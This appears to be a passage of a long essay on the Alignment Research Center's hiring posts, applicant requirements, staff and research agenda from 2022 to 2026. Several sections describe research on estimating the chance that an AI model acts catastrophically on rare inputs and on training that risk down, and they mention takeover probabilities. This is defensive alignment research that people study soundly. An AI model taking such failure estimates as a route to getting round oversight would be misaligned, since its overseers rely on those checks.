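The most critical comment came from Spencer Becker-Kahn, who posts as carboniferous_umbraculum and whose other comments include detailed corrections to other people's calculus and geometry. Becker-Kahn had not studied the whole 2022 paper, but could not see from it why the problems were useful or would be interesting to answer. To Becker-Kahn, the paper's value seemed to depend on its applications to machine learning, yet these appeared only briefly, in the last appendix. The fact that the problems were open was little reason to work on them, since countless random mathematical statements are open too. Becker-Kahn thought a mathematician considering dropping other work for this would have to trust a vision ARC had not yet explained, but still saw clear advantages in the job and thought important work of a similar kind needed doing.

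Christiano and colleagues had partly admitted this. They wrote that neither intended application was straightforward, and that it "should not be obvious" that heuristic arguments would achieve either. In the comments on the Alignment Forum version of the hiring post, Christiano called the criticism reasonable and agreed that what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had written about the uses of heuristic estimators was not particularly clear or complete. He explained that ARC had concentrated on finding an estimator because he was fairly convinced that one would be helpful and thought that designing it was the main technical risk. Now that ARC was hiring, he thought it should publicly explain the value of the work.

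He then described a use that he found more straightforward than ELK, though he had considered it less thoroughly. Suppose that developers have a reliable test for whether an AI's action is catastrophic, but the test is too slow to run on every action. They want to train a model that almost never fails it. Trying the model on many inputs won't reveal a failure that is rare enough, and developers could recognise some dangerous situations but not create them in a laboratory. A heuristic estimator might give the probability of failure in both cases. Developers could repeatedly search for the kinds of situation in which failure was most likely, estimate its probability there, and adjust the model to reduce it. Christiano hoped that this could push the failure rate far below what ordinary training can achieve. The Alignment Research Center later returned to the problem that training can fail to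 control rare events that might cause significant harm.

This is a good answer to the question of what an estimator would be for, but it assumes that ARC can build one accurate enough to rely on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model does something catastrophic only when two internal events happen together, and that each happens once in 100,000 inputs. A million trials would show each event about ten times. If the events are independent, multiplying their rates shows that the catastrophe happens once in ten billion inputs, while testing would almost certainly find nothing. But if the first event causes the second one time in a hundred, the true rate is one in ten million, a thousand times higher, and a million trials would still probably miss it. An estimator would get this right only if a person or program found the argument that connects the two events. In a large neural network,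 that could be as hard as finding the identity behind a³ + b³ = c³.

Becker-Kahn's question therefore mattered to applicants as well as to ARC. A mathematician could have enjoyed the matrix problems without any opinion on whether solving them would make AI safer. But ARC's researchers would have needed such an opinion because ARC wanted them to help choose the problems.

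## How the advice was used and what ARC asks for now, 2022 to 2026

In May 2022, six months after ARC's first hiring post, Charlie Rogers-Smith referred would-be theorists to it in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*. He sorts research jobs by whether the work is theoretical or experimental, and by whether a person leads projects or mainly contributes to other people's. As far as he knew, only ARC had jobs for theorists who would contribute without leading. For those jobs, he writes, readers "should probably just read their hiring post". He adds little else because, he says, he doesn't know much about theoretical work.

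Rogers-Smith suggests two ways for readers to test themselves. The first is to ask whether they could have got into a top doctoral programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science if they had planned their undergraduate years around it, which would be a good sign. The second is to spend about 50 hours reading about one topic in alignment and another 50 trying to say something new about it, for instance by writing a proposal for ELK. He warns them not to conclude much from having little to say, because the point is to find out whether they enjoy the work. ARC's main test was also about enthusiasm, but spending a hundred hours on a topic is a far better test of that than reading a report.

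*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, repeats the four signs of good fit that ARC listed in 2021. The guide calls them "four tests of fit" and offers them to anyone considering theoretical research, whereas ARC had said only that people with these qualities might suit its own jobs especially well. The guide leaves out the excitement about algorithms and counterexamples that ARC had put first, and keeps the sign of having thought about alignment for a long time, which ARC had stopped asking for by June 2023.

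The same advice in all three places doesn't amount to three independent opinions, because Xu gave Rogers-Smith feedback on his guide, Hilton reviewed the 80,000 Hours article, and 80,000 Hours also thanks Rogers-Smith for his help.

Otherwise there is little sign that career advisers used the posts. LessWrong lists six posts that link to the Alignment Research Center's first advertisement. Four are ARC's own and two are copies of Rogers-Smith's guide. Many people may have acted on the advertisement without linking to it, but nobody can count them.

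### Requirements after 2023

In January 2024, seven months after its second post, the Alignment Research Center paused hiring. It expected to reopen in the second half of the year and did not plan to review new expressions of interest before then. Hilton had told a reader in 2023 that applying early brought only a small advantage. Someone who took that advice and spent the rest of the year preparing could have found hiring closed when they were ready to apply. With an employer this small, applying while it is hiring can matter more than a few extra months of study.

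By late November 2026 the Alignment Research Center was taking applications again, mainly for visiting positions, which it offers year-round. Visits typically last ten weeks, though ARC can be flexible, and most of its team joined this way. It will still hire people directly into permanent jobs, but sets "significantly higher requirements" for them. Most successful candidates have a strong theoretical background, for example in mathematics, physics or computer science. Experience of experimental machine learning is now a plus but not required. Readers cannot work out the odds of success from either hiring post or the hiring page, because ARC does not give the number of applicants.

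ARC is more specific about the level it expects when it recruits through MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. In the 2026 MATS entry, *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, ARC asks for mathematical maturity and a background in mathematics, physics or computer science "at the level of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university". Applicants must also communicate well about technical subjects, be interested in ARC's wider research plans, and be potentially interested in working there full-time by September 2027. Knowledge of machine learning theory and basic experience with small neural networks are optional extras.

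ARC also prefers people who can do productive research without a formal problem statement. Another entry, also titled *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, describes this ability as essential because ARC's researchers spend much of their time looking for the right way to formalize a problem. This is probably the hardest of these requirements for a student to judge, because a mathematics degree consists largely of problems that somebody else has stated, and a student can do very well without ever deciding what the question should be.

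A visitor trained in statistical physics describes two weeks of work at ARC in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). The visitor had thought ELK made sense as philosophy but could not connect it with experiments on existing models. By December 2025 the problems were "astonishingly concrete", and researchers spent their days arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. ARC gave the visitor small projects suited to a physicist. It seemed to run much like a university computer science lab, with regular meetings to resolve whatever was holding up a project.

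### The people ARC hired

The Alignment Research Center lists five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. According to their biographies at MATS, Hilton has a doctorate in set theory, a branch of pure mathematics, and worked at OpenAI on learning from human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability. Lecomte studied computational complexity at Stanford before moving into AI safety. Winer's background is in statistical physics, where he studied how large numbers of objects following simple rules can produce complicated behaviour. Wu had already worked on other approaches to interpretability, including one based on formal proofs about models.

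These backgrounds match what ARC has asked for since 2023 but are stronger than its posts require. Christiano, Hilton and Lecomte have doctorates, and Winer was a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton when he made the invitation to visit that led to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*. ARC has never required a doctorate, but applicants without one should expect to compete with people who have one.

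These five are weak evidence that theoretical training makes people good at this research. ARC chose them partly for that training, and few people without it got the job, so there are few people to compare them with. Five is also a small number. Even if all five were doing excellent work, luck could explain much of it. If each had only a 55% chance of success, all five would still succeed about one time in twenty. The count also includes only current staff, so it leaves out anyone who left because the work went badly.

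Matolcsi, a mathematician who left ARC after 15 months, writes in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that he liked his colleagues and the workplace but doubted the research from the start. He spent most of his time there asking Christiano and Xu versions of three questions, among them what it means for an argument to explain a model's behaviour. Their answers sounded convincing, but when he thought them through alone, he found that he did not understand them. After half a year they were repeating the same arguments. In 2025 Matolcsi concluded that either the research was fundamentally unsound or he had failed to grasp its basics, and that his time there had been unproductive either way. A former colleague replied that the dispute was about details several layers down in the argument, not the basics.

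Matolcsi had the mathematics ARC wanted, as far as his account shows, but he did not believe the work would help. Neither hiring post had asked for that belief. ARC now lists interest in its wider plans as essential for MATS applicants, which may screen out some people in his position, though Matolcsi himself was interested in those plans and argued about them for more than a year. He thinks colleagues who worked on narrower questions could reasonably leave the larger ones to others.

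Matolcsi stayed partly because he was bad at coding and saw few other places where a mathematician could work on AI safety. Rogers-Smith's remark that only ARC had such jobs would have encouraged the same belief. But when Matolcsi finally applied elsewhere, the European AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute both offered him jobs. He joined the AI Office, where he works on enforcing regulation, and enjoys it more than any of his earlier research.

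### The research in 2026

ARC still wants to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, but it now has a definite standard for how good the explanation must be. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, calls this the Matching Sampling Principle. Researchers ordinarily estimate a network's average behaviour by sampling, which means running it on many random inputs and averaging the results. According to the principle, for any network design and any degree of precision, there is a method that works from the network's internal description, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design.

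A single artificial neuron is enough to show the difference. Suppose it receives two independent random inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. It multiplies them by its weights, 3 and 4, and adds the results. If the sum is positive it outputs the sum, and otherwise it outputs 0. Someone who samples the outputs will find that they vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 2.9, and will need about 85,000 runs to bring the typical error of the average down to 0.01. Someone who looks at the weights can reason that the sum is also normally distributed, with variance 3² + 4² = 25, and calculate the answer directly:

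average output = 5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

In a large network, the inputs to later neurons are generally neither independent nor normally distributed, so this formula no longer works. Winer's best example of progress is an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of layered network. From the weights, it estimates the average output to within a chosen error, with less computation than sampling.

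That result is for networks with random weights, but a useful AI has trained weights. ARC therefore plans to track structure as training adds it to the model, and to turn it into advice that improves the estimate. Researchers would then estimate the probability that the model does something catastrophic, and train it until the estimate is acceptably small. They would also need a precise definition of good behaviour and a way to handle real inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT. The algorithm for random networks is real progress on the first part of this plan, but only weak evidence that the other parts will work.

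Such estimates would matter most for failures too rare to show up in testing, the use Christiano described in 2023. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* gives an example. If researchers could show that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, they could put the probability of the catastrophe below 10⁻³⁰ without ever observing one.

It is again difficult to show that the conditions are independent. Winer therefore wants to divide a model into simple pieces that cannot "conspire" with one another. He says ARC's rule is that researchers must never assume that behaviour they haven't seen resembles behaviour they have. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, an estimator may not rely on the assumption that they do so in general. Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for methods that obey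 this rule. This helps explain why ARC wants people who can work without a formal problem.

The new agenda also makes a wider range of specialists useful. Winer thinks ARC could ask one academic to extend the algorithm to transformers (the design behind today's language models), another to think about Turing machines, and another to study a system from condensed matter physics. In 2023 Hilton saw only a weak case for preferring physicists. The builder's and breaker's roles remain, since ARC offers MATS participants projects developing estimation algorithms and finding counterexamples to existing ones.

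Both career guides suggest writing an ELK proposal as an exercise, but this no longer resembles most of the daily work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest ARC launched with the competition site AIcrowd, is a closer match. Entrants try to improve on ARC's estimation algorithms for random multilayer perceptrons.

### Christiano's return

Christiano had left ARC to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In August 2026 he announced that he was back as executive director, with Hilton as vice-president of research, and that he expected ARC to grow quickly. He described ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second, which he gives less than an even chance, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so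 that a training process able to produce a complicated network could also produce an explanation of how it works.

He estimated that ARC had roughly a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI made its researchers' labour obsolete. He still considered the work an exceptional opportunity because he expected the next few years of it to reduce the risk of an AI takeover slightly, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He also saw a significant probability that, if ARC's approach was going to fail, ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months. Someone who joins permanently should therefore be prepared for the research to change completely within a year.

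The prospect of a quick answer is partly a response to doubts like Matolcsi's. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, ARC recommends his objections to readers who want to examine its plans in detail. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a commenter who had returned to ARC, evidently Christiano, wrote that ARC had much clearer answers to most of the questions in 2026 than in 2025. He did not know whether Matolcsi would find them more comforting, but thought they were bolder and easier to prove wrong. Such answers would at least spare a new researcher some of the circular argument that Matolcsi describes.

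Christiano also promised another hiring round for researchers within a few months. ARC had not announced one on its blog by 12 November. It was taking applications by late November, but had not said whether this was the promised round.

### Whether mathematical training still matters

ARC's researchers already use AI extensively in their technical work. When Christiano returned, he advertised for an automation lead to build better tools, organise ARC's use of AI and secure access to models and computing power, so that ARC could automate itself as quickly as possible. By late November, ARC was only "tentatively accepting" expressions of interest from automation engineers and had no timetable for hiring any.

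In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported, in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Mathematicians have long had fast methods for calculating the determinant. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. This result is in computational complexity, Lecomte's field, which Hilton named in 2023 as important to ARC's work. A reader who hoped to be useful to ARC mainly by proving difficult theorems now has to compete with AI.

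But VP ≠ VNP had an exact statement for more than forty years before anyone proved it, and a computer can check the proof, whereas ARC often has no exact statement to prove. An AI could fill in Xu's table of the two cameras instantly, but someone would still have to decide whether "no" is an acceptable answer when the diamond is safe and a camera has been hacked, which a proof checker can't determine. Christiano expects that AI systems may keep producing "slop" in conceptual research for some time, even while they speed up nearly everything else, which would leave human attention as the bottleneck. If he is right, the scarce skill is choosing and framing questions. Mathematical training would still matter, because a person has to understand a formal statement well enough to notice that it isn't what they meant.

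There are good reasons to doubt that this will last. ARC's progress has made some of its questions easier to hand over to AI. Once researchers agree to judge an estimator by whether it beats sampling, a computer can score each attempt, and an AI can make thousands of attempts without anyone framing each problem separately. Christiano's forecasts also leave little time. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. In November he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that there was maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Such a system would be much better than people at almost everything, presumably including deciding which questions to ask. Patel summarises Christiano's view of the plan for alignment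 as the hope that AI systems will work out the solution themselves.

The case for human judgment describes late 2026 well, but it is a poor basis for a plan that takes many years. Rogers-Smith wrote in 2022 that doctorates would not look good if human-level AI were five years away, and would be less of a problem if it were fifteen. 80,000 Hours says a doctorate takes four to six years and argues that the decision to start one shouldn't depend much on such forecasts, but it assumed that transformative AI was plausible by the end of the 2030s. Christiano's forecast is much shorter, though he calls it extremely uncertain. If he is right, a student who starts a doctorate now to qualify for ARC could easily finish after ARC has stopped needing human theorists. Someone who already knows the mathematics takes a much smaller risk, since a visit to ARC lasts about ten weeks.
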